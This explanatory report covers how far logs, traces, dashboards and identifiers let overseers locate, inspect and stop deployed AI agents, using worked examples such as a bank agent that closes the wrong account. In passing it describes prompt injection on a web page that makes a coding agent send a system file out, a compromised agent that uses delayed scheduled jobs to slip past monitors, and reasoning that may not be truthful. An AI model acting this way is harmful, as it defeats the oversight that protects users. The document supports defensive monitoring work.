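# Whether monitoring logs, dashboards and transcripts let overseers intervene in deployed AI systems

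## What is a running AI agent, and what does an overseer see of it?

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Companies sell agents that repair code, answer customers' questions or operate a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) opens with Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. Operator orders groceries and books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling much as a person would.

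An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch an agent and step in when something goes wrong. Overseers usually read logs, dashboards, alerts and transcripts rather than dealing with the agent itself. Whether those records are enough to let an overseer intervene depends a good deal on which machine wrote them and who owns that machine.

### One step of an agent

When a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an invoicing program rounds its totals wrongly, the request goes first to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes the user's input and uses a language model to generate either tool calls or replies. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of the available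 tools and the conversation so far into one long text, which it sends to an inference server, a machine that holds the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds them can run, examine and retrain it.

The server runs the text through the weights, computing a very large set of intermediate numbers called activations. It produces new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The new text may begin with a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and what to do with it. Here the tool call might be a command to run the invoicing program's tests.

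So far the model has only produced text. The harness acts on that text by running the command, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the damage a bad command can do. The tests fail, so the harness adds the error message to the text and sends it all back to the inference server. Suppose the next tool call downloads a library from a public package registry. The download leaves a trace of the agent's activity on an outside machine whose owner may never have heard of the agent.

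Between calls, the model typically keeps no memory of the task beyond what the harness sends back. The amount of text the harness can send is limited by the model's context window, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines as the maximum number of tokens for one inference call, including both input and output. An agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so the harness has to manage what stays in it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, and engineers responded by adding context resets to the harness. Overseers should therefore be aware that the complete history of a run may differ from what the model had in front of it at any given step, and that a change to the harness can change an agent's behaviour even when the model's weights stay the same.

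### Whose machines these are

The agent's parts may belong to three or four organisations, though the programmer in the example probably thinks of it as one thing. Codex CLI, the version of Codex that a user starts from a command line, sends web requests from the user's computer to OpenAI's API. OpenAI holds the weights, the programmer holds the invoicing program, and someone else holds the package registry.

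Other products divide these parts differently. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older arrangement in which the agent shared a container (a packaged computing environment) with the code it ran and the customer's credentials, so if the container failed, the run was lost. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, the harness runs apart from the sandbox. They are connected by an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, to which software can add entries but in which it cannot rewrite old ones. Anthropic claims that one can reconstruct a whole run from this log at any point, though this covers only what passed between the model and its tools, not the model's activations. In a talk that AI Engineer put online, an Anthropic speaker said that, commercially, the customer owns the product, the task and the context, while Anthropic runs the loop,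 the sandbox, the credentials and session management.

So the fullest record of the same repair to the invoicing program could be on the programmer's own computer or on Anthropic's servers, depending on the arrangement.

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and history, and a single set of weights can serve many instances at once. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, note that instances of the same underlying system can behave differently because they have different prompts and tools. They also note that an agent can start other agents, for example by calling copies of itself. Stopping the original may then require stopping its sub-agents too, and when they wrote, methods for detecting when an agent had created a sub-agent were lacking.

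### The records and the people who read them

A log is a time-ordered record of events written by software. In the invoicing example, the harness, the inference server and the package registry each write one. A trace links log entries so that a reader can follow one task through every model call and tool call. A transcript is the text record of one run, containing instructions, model output, tool calls, tool results and sometimes the chain of thought. It is the most readable of these records and also grows the longest.

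Overseers can't read ten thousand transcripts a day, so they also rely on summaries. A dashboard displays totals, rates and alerts computed from many logs. An alert is a message that software sends when a measure crosses a threshold, such as when the number of failed commands in an hour doubles. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads activity and flags what looks wrong. Kolt calls using AI agents to watch other AI agents promising but potentially perilous, because the watching agents can fail in the same ways.

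Which of these a person can see depends on their role. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use. One company can do both, but Microsoft, in an example from Chan and colleagues, deploys OpenAI's models in its products without having developed them. The table gives each party's usual position, but contracts and products vary, so the last column in particular may not hold in every case.

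| Party | What it usually sees | What it can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The product's view of the run, and the results | Interrupt the run, refuse an approval, withdraw a password or key |
| Deployer | Inputs and outputs of the instances it runs, if it keeps them; dashboards and alerts | End instances, change their instructions, tools and permissions |
| Developer | The weights; for models it hosts, the requests that reach its servers | Retrain or withdraw the model, block an account |
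| Tool or service provider | Requests to its own service only | Refuse or limit those requests |
| Compute provider | Which customer uses how much hardware | Cut off the machines |
| Outside investigator or regulator | What the others hand over | Ask or order the others to act |

The deployer has the best overall view of an agent because it has access to the inputs and outputs by default. But Chan and colleagues add that it may choose not to collect or store the inputs, out of respect for its users' privacy, so even the deployer may lack a record of them.

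### Observability and controllability

The table separates seeing from acting, a distinction control theory has described with the terms "observability" and "controllability" since the early 1960s. *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) credits both concepts to the engineer Rudolf Kalman. A system is observable if one can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs, and controllable if inputs can move it from any starting state to any desired state in finite time. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines a system's state as the minimum information about its past needed to predict the effect of that past on its future.

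For linear systems the mathematics is short. Write x for the state, u for the input and v for the output:

```
dx/dt = Ax + Bu
v = Cx + Du
```

The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B how inputs affect the state, C how the state affects the output, and D how the input directly affects the output. Gilbert rewrites the state x in coordinates that evolve independently, which is possible when the characteristic roots of A are all different. The system is then controllable if the input affects every coordinate (the rewritten B has no row of zeros) and observable if every coordinate affects the output (the rewritten C has no column of zeros).

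It is easy to have one property without the other:

```
dx/dt = -x
v = x
```

Anyone who reads v knows x exactly, but nobody can influence x because u does not appear in the equations. Someone using a read-only dashboard is in roughly this position. If the equations are instead dx/dt = -x + u and v = 0, the operator can drive x to any value but gets no information about it from v. Someone who can cut the power to a server room without knowing what is running inside is in a similar position.

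Gilbert proves that any linear system of this kind divides into at most four parts: one both observable and controllable, one only observable, one only controllable, and one neither. Kalman shows that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both. If any of the other parts is unstable, it can still grow until the physical system breaks. Gilbert calls these cases hidden instabilities.

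His other result seems more relevant to agents, because they are assembled from parts. Two subsystems, each fully controllable and observable, can form a composite that is neither. In his simplest example, an engineer feeds the same input to two identical subsystems. The input can drive either subsystem to any state, but the difference between them shrinks at a fixed rate whatever the input, because d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂).

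None of the theorems applies directly to an AI agent, because they concern linear systems and language models are not linear. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear problems in this context. The definitions are still useful. On Kalman's definition, the state of the invoicing agent would include the weights, the current contents of the context window, the files and processes in the sandbox, and whatever the agent has changed in outside services. Recording enough to work out all of this is a demanding standard for a log. Software companies use "observability" far more loosely, for products that collect logs and traces, and a deployer can buy many of these products without being able to work out the state of its agents.

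### Three tasks and three kinds of access

Suppose the invoicing agent has deleted a table of customer records. The overseer has to locate the instance responsible, inspect it to establish what it did and why, and correct it by stopping it, undoing its effects or changing its future behaviour. Locating and inspecting are mainly problems of observability, and correcting is mainly a problem of controllability, but the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, an overseer who can stop any of four hundred instances but doesn't know which one deleted the table has to guess which one to stop or stop them all.

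What an overseer can do about each task depends on their access. Logged access means seeing only what software recorded, during or after the run. It can support locating and inspecting, but it isn't enough to stop an agent. Remote access means querying or commanding a system through an interface that someone else controls, such as a cancel button in a hosted product or a setting that lets a customer change the agent's instructions. It works only while the interface works, and only for the commands its owner chose to offer. Direct access means being able to run, examine and change the model, or the machines it runs on. An overseer with direct access to the weights can run the model again on the same context, read its activations or retrain it, and one with direct access to the machines can shut them down.

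An overseer may have different kinds of access to different parts of a running agent. A programmer who runs Codex CLI, for example, has direct access to the harness and the files, but remote access to the model. These differences also complicate the word "deployed", which Chan and colleagues use for any agent in use, including one that only its developer's own staff use. Agents under internal evaluation are a borderline case. They run on similar systems and leave similar records, but their overseers work for the developer and can have direct access that a customer would not get. Success in overseeing them is therefore weaker evidence about overseeing products that customers use.

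### The visibility proposals

Chan and colleagues contributed much to the idea that agents in particular need a system of records. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They distinguish it from explainability, which is about whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. Their paper assesses three kinds of measure.

Agent identifiers show whether an agent, and possibly which agent, took part in an interaction. An identifier on a request to a website could be as simple as a header, and it could link to an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the instance and the people involved. With real-time monitoring, a deployer or service provider examines activity as it happens and can intervene, for example by pausing a large transaction until the user confirms it. Banks similarly suspend accounts when they suspect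 fraud. Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs so that investigators can later trace a harm to its source.

These match the three tasks fairly well, though not perfectly. Identifiers mostly help overseers locate an agent, logs help them inspect it, and monitoring is the only measure that includes intervention. Monitoring also has the narrowest reach, because a deployer can catch only what it can recognise in real time, and the paper suggests it may work best for violations of clear rules. But it doesn't require anyone to store logs, and some cloud providers were already selling language models on no-logging terms, provided that they could monitor for abuse in real time. Logs can help overseers examine harms that nobody recognised at the time, but if a harm emerges slowly, a deployer may have to keep them well after the agent has stopped running.

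Chan and colleagues did not recommend adopting all these measures at once. When an agent does a person's work, a record of the agent is nearly a record of the person, and a government or company could abuse it. The measures also rely on a deployer between the user and the model, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware has none. For those cases, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on compute providers, who could notice very large operations, and on service providers, who could turn away agents without identifiers. They also concede that visibility is not enough by itself, because the people whom agents harm may have no power to intervene however much they know.

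Kolt approaches AI agents through the law and economics of delegation, where the standard problem is that the person doing the work knows more about it than the person who ordered it. AI agents have an advantage over people here because developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail, which employees don't do. Developers can also read the agents' intermediate reasoning, though Kolt cautions that this reasoning may not reflect how an agent actually operates. Researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with people.

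Kolt observes, however, that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. Monitoring people can help prevent problems, because an employee who expects an audit has a reason to behave. But AI agents do not by default value money or liberty, and Kolt finds it unclear how penalties could deter them. If penalties do not deter agents, a record of an agent's conduct does little good until somebody reads it and acts on it.

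Kolt also argues that agents remain black boxes for technical and institutional reasons. Researchers did not yet understand how the underlying models worked, and attempts to reverse-engineer them still focused mainly on toy versions much smaller than commercial systems. People outside the leading companies also had little information about how those companies designed and tested their agents. Better logs would not remove either obstacle. To address the institutional obstacle, Kolt points to a proposal to give outside auditors more access to the models, including their code and training data.

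## What do logs, traces and dashboards record, and what do they leave out?

Software can log an agent's actions in several places: the developer's servers, the harness, the tools and services the agent calls, and the operating system and network of the machine where it works. A log from any one of these places can include everything it was designed to record and still lack information an overseer needs.

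### Where recording happens

The developer can record the text that reaches its servers and the model's reply, along with the model version, the time taken and the number of tokens. If the reply contains a tool call, the log contains the text of the call but doesn't show whether it was carried out. The next request usually includes a result, but the developer has only what the harness reported.

Some companies send their agents' requests to model developers through a relay server called a gateway. Wang (2026), writing for a company that sells gateways, explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway can record which model answered, how long it took and how many tokens it used. The gateway can't record tool work inside the customer's own application or model calls that bypass it.

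The harness is the best place to record the logic of a task. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) lists what a harness can capture: the user's prompt, the agent's identity, any delegation to a sub-agent, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the final response. The record stops where the harness hands work to something else. If a coding agent runs a command that starts a second program, and that program reads a file nobody mentioned and contacts a server, the harness may log only the command and the text it returned. Wong and Chen add that a logged command does not prove that the corresponding process ran. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), an application's trace may also omit what happens inside scripts the agent generates, compiled programs, and child processes that have no recording code.

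A tool or outside service logs the requests it receives. A bank's database might record that a certain credential closed an account at 14:02, which is better evidence of the closure than anything in the harness's log. But the database normally doesn't record the conversation behind the request, and if forty agents share the credential, its log doesn't show which of them made the request. To link the two logs, the harness has to pass an identifier with the request and the service has to record it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Wong and Chen note that if the software passes no identifier, an overseer with traces from both ends of an MCP connection can still be unable to follow a request across it.

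The operating system can record which processes started, which files they opened or changed, and which network connections they made. The undeclared file in the coding example would appear in these records. A process number does not show whether the process belongs to the main agent, a sub-agent or an unrelated program. Network equipment can record where data went and how much was sent, but usually not the contents, because of encryption. If the model runs on the developer's machines, none of its computation appears in the local operating system's records.

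The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered practitioners' views on monitoring in 2025 through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier. One paper it cites argues that communication delays make it impossible to record the states of all the agents in a large system at the same instant. Employees also sometimes use AI services through personal accounts that their employer doesn't log. These practitioners' reports establish that the gaps exist, but they don't measure how common they are.

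### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for logs, traces and measurements, so that one company's software can read data from another's. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of the facts software might record about a model or agent, and specify which to record by default.

A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. Each span has its own identifier and, unless it is at the top of the trace, the identifier of its parent. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from Copilot, a coding assistant in the VS Code editor. An `invoke_agent` span at the top covers the whole request. Under it, each call to the model has a `chat` span and each use of a tool has an `execute_tool` span.

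OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires spans to record the operation's name and the model's provider. It also requires the agent's name, identifier and version, and the conversation's identifier, when these are available. It recommends recording token counts, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the model's output is), and the reason the model stopped writing. The agent's standing instructions and the messages it received are opt-in. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call, but makes the arguments and the result opt-in.

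So by default the traces record that the agent used a tool, but not what it asked the tool to do. OpenTelemetry leaves out message content by default because it is often sensitive and large, storing it costs money, regulations may restrict it, and the people who maintain a system may have no legitimate reason to read its users' messages. A deployer who wants the content can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry suggests for settings such as testing before release. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference on the span. Copilot has one setting that turns telemetry on and another that adds the content. A deployer could easily turn on the first, see traces arriving, and find out only after an incident that they contain no messages.

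The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, for example, and that version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry said that existing recording software on version 1.36 or earlier should not switch by default, so a company with several agents may have both old and new names in its data. A dashboard that searches for only one name will then miss some agents without reporting an error. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang reports that by 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release there.

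Common names also don't help if the agent's software never emits the data. OpenTelemetry's post on Copilot lists both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as exporting log events and measurements, with Claude Code's traces still in beta.

Researchers have proposed fuller records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes logs with separate entries for reads and writes to an agent's memory, messages between agents, and observations of the environment. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches an audit entry that links a tool call to the session, the agent's plan at the time, the credential that permitted the call, and the version of the policy that authorised it. An investigator could use such entries to find which calls used a particular permission after the plan changed. The entry is an illustration, not output from a working product.

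### A trace of the wrong account

Suppose that a bank runs a customer service agent. Maria Keller asks it to close her old savings account, and it closes Martin Keller's instead. If the bank follows the OpenTelemetry conventions, its trace might have six spans:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Default fields | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent` account-support | Agent version 2.3; conversation 58; 9.4 s | Standing instructions; Maria Keller's request |
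| 2 | 1 | `chat` | 1,850 tokens in, 42 out; stopped to call a tool; 2.1 s | Tool call: find accounts for "M. Keller" |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool` find_accounts | No error; 0.3 s | Result: Maria Keller, 4471; Martin Keller, 4417 |
| 4 | 1 | `chat` | 2,010 tokens in, 310 out, of which 268 reasoning; stopped to call a tool; 3.8 s | Tool call: close account 4417 |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool` close_account | No error; 0.6 s | Argument: 4417. Result: "OK" |
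| 6 | 1 | `chat` | 2,350 tokens in, 65 out; finished normally; 1.9 s | "Your savings account is now closed." |

The default fields show which version of the agent ran, in which conversation, and that it looked up some accounts and then called the tool that closes one. Every span ended without an error because the software did what the model told it to do, so nothing in these fields indicates a problem. They also omit the number of the closed account, so an overseer who hears of the mistake some other way cannot use this trace to find out which account to reopen.

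The opt-in fields are much more useful. The search in span 3 returned both customers with the right account numbers, and by span 5 the agent was closing the wrong account, so the error arose in span 4, when the model wrote the tool call, and not in the search tool. The fields also give the bank the number of the account to restore. All of this requires the bank to have added recording code to its own tools. Without that code for `close_account`, span 5 would be missing, although span 4 would still show the model stopping to call a tool.

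Even with every field switched on, the trace does not contain the state of the bank's database. It shows that the tool returned the text "OK", but the account might have closed at once, or the tool might have placed the request in a queue. The trace also has no field for the earlier state of Martin Keller's account, such as its balance or the payments due from it. The bank would need this information to undo the damage properly, and has to get it from the database's own logs and backups.

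The trace also ends after 9.4 seconds. If closing an account in span 5 causes another program to cancel the account's standing payments that night, the trace doesn't include the cancellation.

Finally, no field records why the model picked 4417. It may have confused two similar numbers, or taken the last account on the list. The count of 268 reasoning tokens shows that the model wrote something before it acted. If the bank receives and stores that text, it may find an explanation there, though the explanation may not be truthful.

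### Matching the agent's words to the machine's actions

System-level tracing compares what the model wrote with what the machine did, mainly to record consequences outside the harness. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this without any changes to the agent. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every new process, opened file and network connection.

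AgentSight copies the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption. It also records process, file and network activity by the agent and every process descended from it. It then matches actions to replies by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action followed the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, address or command in the reply reappears in the action. A second language model reads the matched record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

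In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent that was building a program to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model concluded that the actions did not fit the agent's goal. In another test, six coding agents shared a repository, and the record showed some of them waiting on files that others had locked. Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight added 0.4% to 4.9% to the running time of three tasks with Claude Code, which is low enough for ordinary use. But their evidence of effectiveness comes from case studies, and they give no rates of missed attacks or false alarms.

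Timing and process ancestry are unreliable ways to trace an effect to an agent when the effect comes later. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe a compromised agent that schedules a job with the operating system. An hour later, the system's scheduler, which does not descend from the agent, runs the job. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss this event because it follows only the agent's descendants.

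AgentLoupe, a tool built by Bao and colleagues, labels each exchange with the model and tracks the label in the kernel. The label passes to any process the agent starts, to any file that process writes, and to any process that later opens the file. In two staged attacks, one delayed and the other spread across two sessions, Bao and colleagues traced the harmful action back to the exchange that caused it. AgentLoupe slowed three test tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

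Bao and colleagues did not run AgentSight on the same attacks, so its failure there is inferred from its design, though the inference is fairly safe. The accuracy of the labels is less certain, because the researchers have not measured how often a label spreads too far or fails to spread. On a busy server, a label that spread to most of the files would connect the agent to almost everything and be of little use to an investigator.

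Wong and Chen are more wary of automatic links, since a wrong link can attribute one agent's actions to another. Their tool, ExecWeave, links a logged command to a process only if exactly one process in its record fits. Their tests confirmed this behaviour but also showed that when the right process is missing from the record, a wrong one may be the only match left. Processes do go missing, because ExecWeave's portable collector checks the machine at intervals and a short process can start and finish between two checks. The collector also raised median running times by 62% to 409% across three workloads, which would be hard to justify on a production system.

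All of these tools have to run on the machine where the agent acts. The bank could install one if it ran the harness on its own servers, but a customer of a hosted agent usually could not. If the bank's database runs on another machine, a tool on the harness's machine would record a connection to the database but not the changes inside it, such as the night-time cancellation of Martin Keller's payments.

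### What a dashboard averages away

OpenTelemetry's post describes two standard dashboard measures, how long model calls take and how many tokens they use. These help a company estimate costs and notice when a service slows down, but neither would have looked unusual when the agent closed the wrong account.

Even a success rate, which seems more relevant, can hide serious harm. Suppose the bank's agent completes 10,000 runs in a week and ten of them do serious harm. If someone or something recognises all ten and the dashboard counts them as failures, it shows a 99.9% success rate. If the dashboard counts a run as a failure only when a span contains an error, the run involving Martin Keller's account counts as a success, and the rate could be 100%.

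Harmless failures also make the trend hard to see. If each run has a 1% chance of failing harmlessly, perhaps because a connection times out, an average week has 100 such failures, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). If the serious failures then double from ten to twenty, the expected total rises from 110 to 120, which is within normal weekly variation. A separate count of disputed account closures would probably reveal the doubling, but someone has to think of counting them beforehand. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops worried about this, saying it was often unclear what to monitor and mentioning the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easy to find.

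Sampling removes more. To save storage, a deployer can keep a random share of its traces and delete the rest. If it keeps a share p, and k runs did serious harm, the chance that it keeps none of the harmful ones is:

```
P(none kept) = (1 − p)^k
```

If ten runs cause harm, a deployer that keeps 1% of its traces has about a 90% chance of keeping none from those ten. If it keeps 10%, it still has about a 35% chance of keeping none. It would have to keep about 26% to have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, and a single trace would not help the customers in the other nine runs.

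The deployer could choose traces by a rule instead of at random, but the obvious rules don't help much here. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that software should supply at the start of a span because they matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of these shows whether a run will go wrong. If the deployer waits until the run ends, it can keep every run that was slow or produced an error, but the run that closed Martin Keller's account was not slow and produced no error. The bank would do better to keep every run that closes an account, since it knows in advance that this action can do harm. OpenTelemetry's separate storage for content also offers some protection, because the software should upload the content whether or not the span is in the sample.

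Records can be hard to review even when a deployer keeps all of them. Many products display message content as raw structured data, which OpenTelemetry acknowledges is difficult to read. *LEDGER* (2026) treats capturing records and reviewing them as separate problems. It organizes captured records around an agent's claims, actions and checks, so that a reviewer can trace a reported result to the evidence for it. This helps only with evidence that the software captured.

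### What organisations leave out on purpose

Some gaps are deliberate, often to protect users' privacy, as Chan and colleagues noted. Privacy can also keep outside investigators from reading logs that do exist. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and the company's promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

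One response is to share patterns instead of individual records. Rao and colleagues give the example of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, whose designers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Patterns may be enough to show that agents are closing a growing number of accounts, but they can't identify Martin Keller's account.

A company can also remove the content before exporting its records. TrueFoundry, the gateway company that Wang writes for, lets customers remove its input and output fields from exported spans while keeping token counts, timings and model details. *Clawed and Dangerous* suggests replacing a tool call's arguments and results with a hash, a short code computed from the original text. An investigator who later obtains the original can compute the hash again and check that it matches, so the log never has to contain the text. This works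 well for long documents but offers little privacy for a four-digit account number, because anyone could compute an ordinary hash for all 10,000 possibilities and look for the match.

The available records also depend on how long a company keeps them. OpenTelemetry doesn't set a retention period, and Wang advises companies to decide on one before they turn on content capture. If the bank deletes message content after 30 days and Martin Keller notices the closure after six weeks, the bank may have only the default fields left, unless the law requires it to keep more.

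Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to store the customer's content. OpenAI's article on the Codex agent loop explains that the harness resends the whole conversation with every request, so OpenAI doesn't need a stored copy. The conversation includes the model's earlier reasoning, which the harness holds only in encrypted form. OpenAI keeps the key and decrypts the reasoning on its servers when a request arrives, without storing it. After an incident, the customer may therefore have the only copy of the reasoning but be unable to read it, because OpenAI holds the key.

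Customers without such contracts may not receive the raw reasoning either. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary written by a model instead of the chain of thought. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long chains of thought, and told customers who needed the raw text to contact its sales staff. In both cases, the developer's servers still produce the full text. If the bank's agent ran on a model sold on these terms, the 268 reasoning tokens in span 4 might reach the bank as a sentence or two, which might omit an important detail, such as a mix-up between 4471 and 4417.

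## Can the records show which agent is responsible and where it is running?

When Martin Keller finds that his savings account is gone, the bank can see that somebody closed it, but not which of its agents did. To locate the agent, the bank needs a different record for each step of the search. It has to trace the closure to a credential (a password, key or token that software presents to prove it may use a service) and then to an instance. From there it can look for the account the instance works under, the model version and the machines it runs on.

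| Step | Record that can supply it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the closure to a credential | The database's log | The database accepts requests without a login |
| From the credential to an instance | A register of which instance holds which credential, or an identifier sent with the request | Several instances share the credential |
| From the instance to an account and its owner | The deployer's register of agents, or the developer's account records | The agent serves many people, and nobody records whom it served on each task |
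| From the instance to a model version | The agent's trace, or the developer's request log | The trace names only the product |
| From the instance to its machines | The record of where each harness and sandbox started | The agent has moved some of its work to other machines |

An agent can be running in several places at once, because its harness, sandbox and weights may be on different companies' machines. Shutting down the sandbox temporarily stops the agent's commands, but if the harness is still running, it may be able to open another sandbox and continue.

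### What an identifier identifies

An investigator could complete most of these steps using the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed. They describe identifiers as a broader kind of watermark that covers an agent's use of outside services as well as the text and images it produces.

To single out an instance, an identifier has to be unique. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) puts this formally. An attribute i identifies the agents in a domain, such as one company's network, if every agent has a value for it and:

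```
value(i, x₁) ≠ value(i, x₂)   for any two different agents x₁ and x₂
```

A version tag, such as "Agent version 2.3" in the bank's trace, fails this test because agents from the same release share it. The paper calls it a partial identifier, which distinguishes groups of agents but not individual ones. If every wrongful closure came from version 2.3, the bank could withdraw that version without working out which instances were at fault, though it would also stop the ones that were working properly.

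Whether an identifier is unique also depends on the domain. "Conversation 58" identifies one run in the bank's traces, but a payments company that received a request from the same agent couldn't use it to identify the run. This is one reason the paper prefers identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique everywhere and need no central provider.

Even a unique name in a log can be false. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability, describes a hypothetical log in which an intruder identifies itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". It warns against assuming from the name that Anthropic told the agent to break in, since someone else may have sent it. Websites have a similar problem with user-agent strings, the short texts that browsers and agents send to identify themselves, because any program can copy one.

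A digital signature is much harder to copy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each web request with a private key, and a website can check the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. By itself, it doesn't identify the user or instance behind the request, so a website with a complaint would still need OpenAI to search its logs.

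It may be desirable for agents not to always name their users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should identify themselves, because a website can't tell a malicious bot from an agent whose only identification is a customer's valid password. But it suggests that by default an agent should show that someone has authorised it without naming that person. Investigators would then have to get the name from whoever keeps the record of the authorisation.

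### Shared credentials

A shared credential prevents investigators from tracing an action to a particular agent. Even when they find the agent, it can also hide who is accountable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared credentials first among the causes of unclear accountability, ahead of agents that serve several people without a record of each task and identity systems that don't link agents to people properly.

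How much a shared credential hides depends on how many agents use it and how busy they are. If the bank captures tool arguments, it can search its traces for account 4417 and the sharing hardly matters. If it keeps only the default fields, it has to match times. Suppose N agents share the credential, each sends r requests per second at random moments, and the bank can match the clocks of its database and its traces to within a window of w seconds. The expected number of innocent agents with a request in the same window as the harmful one is:

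```
(N − 1) × (1 − e^(−rw))
```

If forty agents each send one request a minute, a one-second window will contain an average of about 0.6 requests from other agents, and the bank could single out the right agent about half the time. With 1,000 agents, the average rises to about 17. Agents that start work together or copy each other would be harder to separate because their requests would bunch up.

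*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each agent a persistent identifier tied to a named owner, and not letting agents run on shared credentials or on those of the people they work for. It adds that mature standards already provide the technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stricter credentials that cover a limited scope, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred to another agent. It proposes that developers build the systems that issue credentials, that deployers recheck the credentials whenever an agent or its model changes, and that cloud platforms tie each credential to the environment it was issued for, so that a thief could not use it elsewhere.

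Separate credentials also let an overseer cut off one agent. If the bank revokes a credential that forty agents share, it stops all forty. But anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can make valid credentials under any name, and the logs will then show the wrong agent or one that doesn't exist.

### Adoption by late 2026

Most organisations seem far from having records that show this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed companies for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Its announcement, *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*, reports that 85% used agents in production. Some 52% gave agents workload identities, which belong to software rather than a person, and 43% relied on shared service accounts. These two figures overlap because a company can do both.

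In another survey, with the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. Another 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a register within a year, and 8% had none. The Cloud Security Alliance also found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys to log agents in. These keys stay valid until somebody changes them. According to Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 47% of security chiefs were confident they could identify all the agents in their environment.

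Companies that sell identity software were involved in all of these surveys, and they benefit if the problem looks large. The surveys also record what respondents believe about their systems, and nobody tested whether those beliefs were correct. Still, respondents have little reason to make their own controls sound worse than they are, so I doubt the controls are much better than these figures suggest.

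Websites and other outside services get even less help identifying agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agent products and found that only seven published stable user-agent strings and network address ranges that a website could check. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and ordinary home or local addresses, so they looked like people browsing. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity frameworks for agents would work at scale.

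### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented attempt to locate misbehaving agents involved models that OpenAI was evaluating internally with deliberately reduced safeguards, not a deployed product. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and, mainly, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block such work in its products. The models also had "reduced cyber refusals" (OpenAI, 2026).

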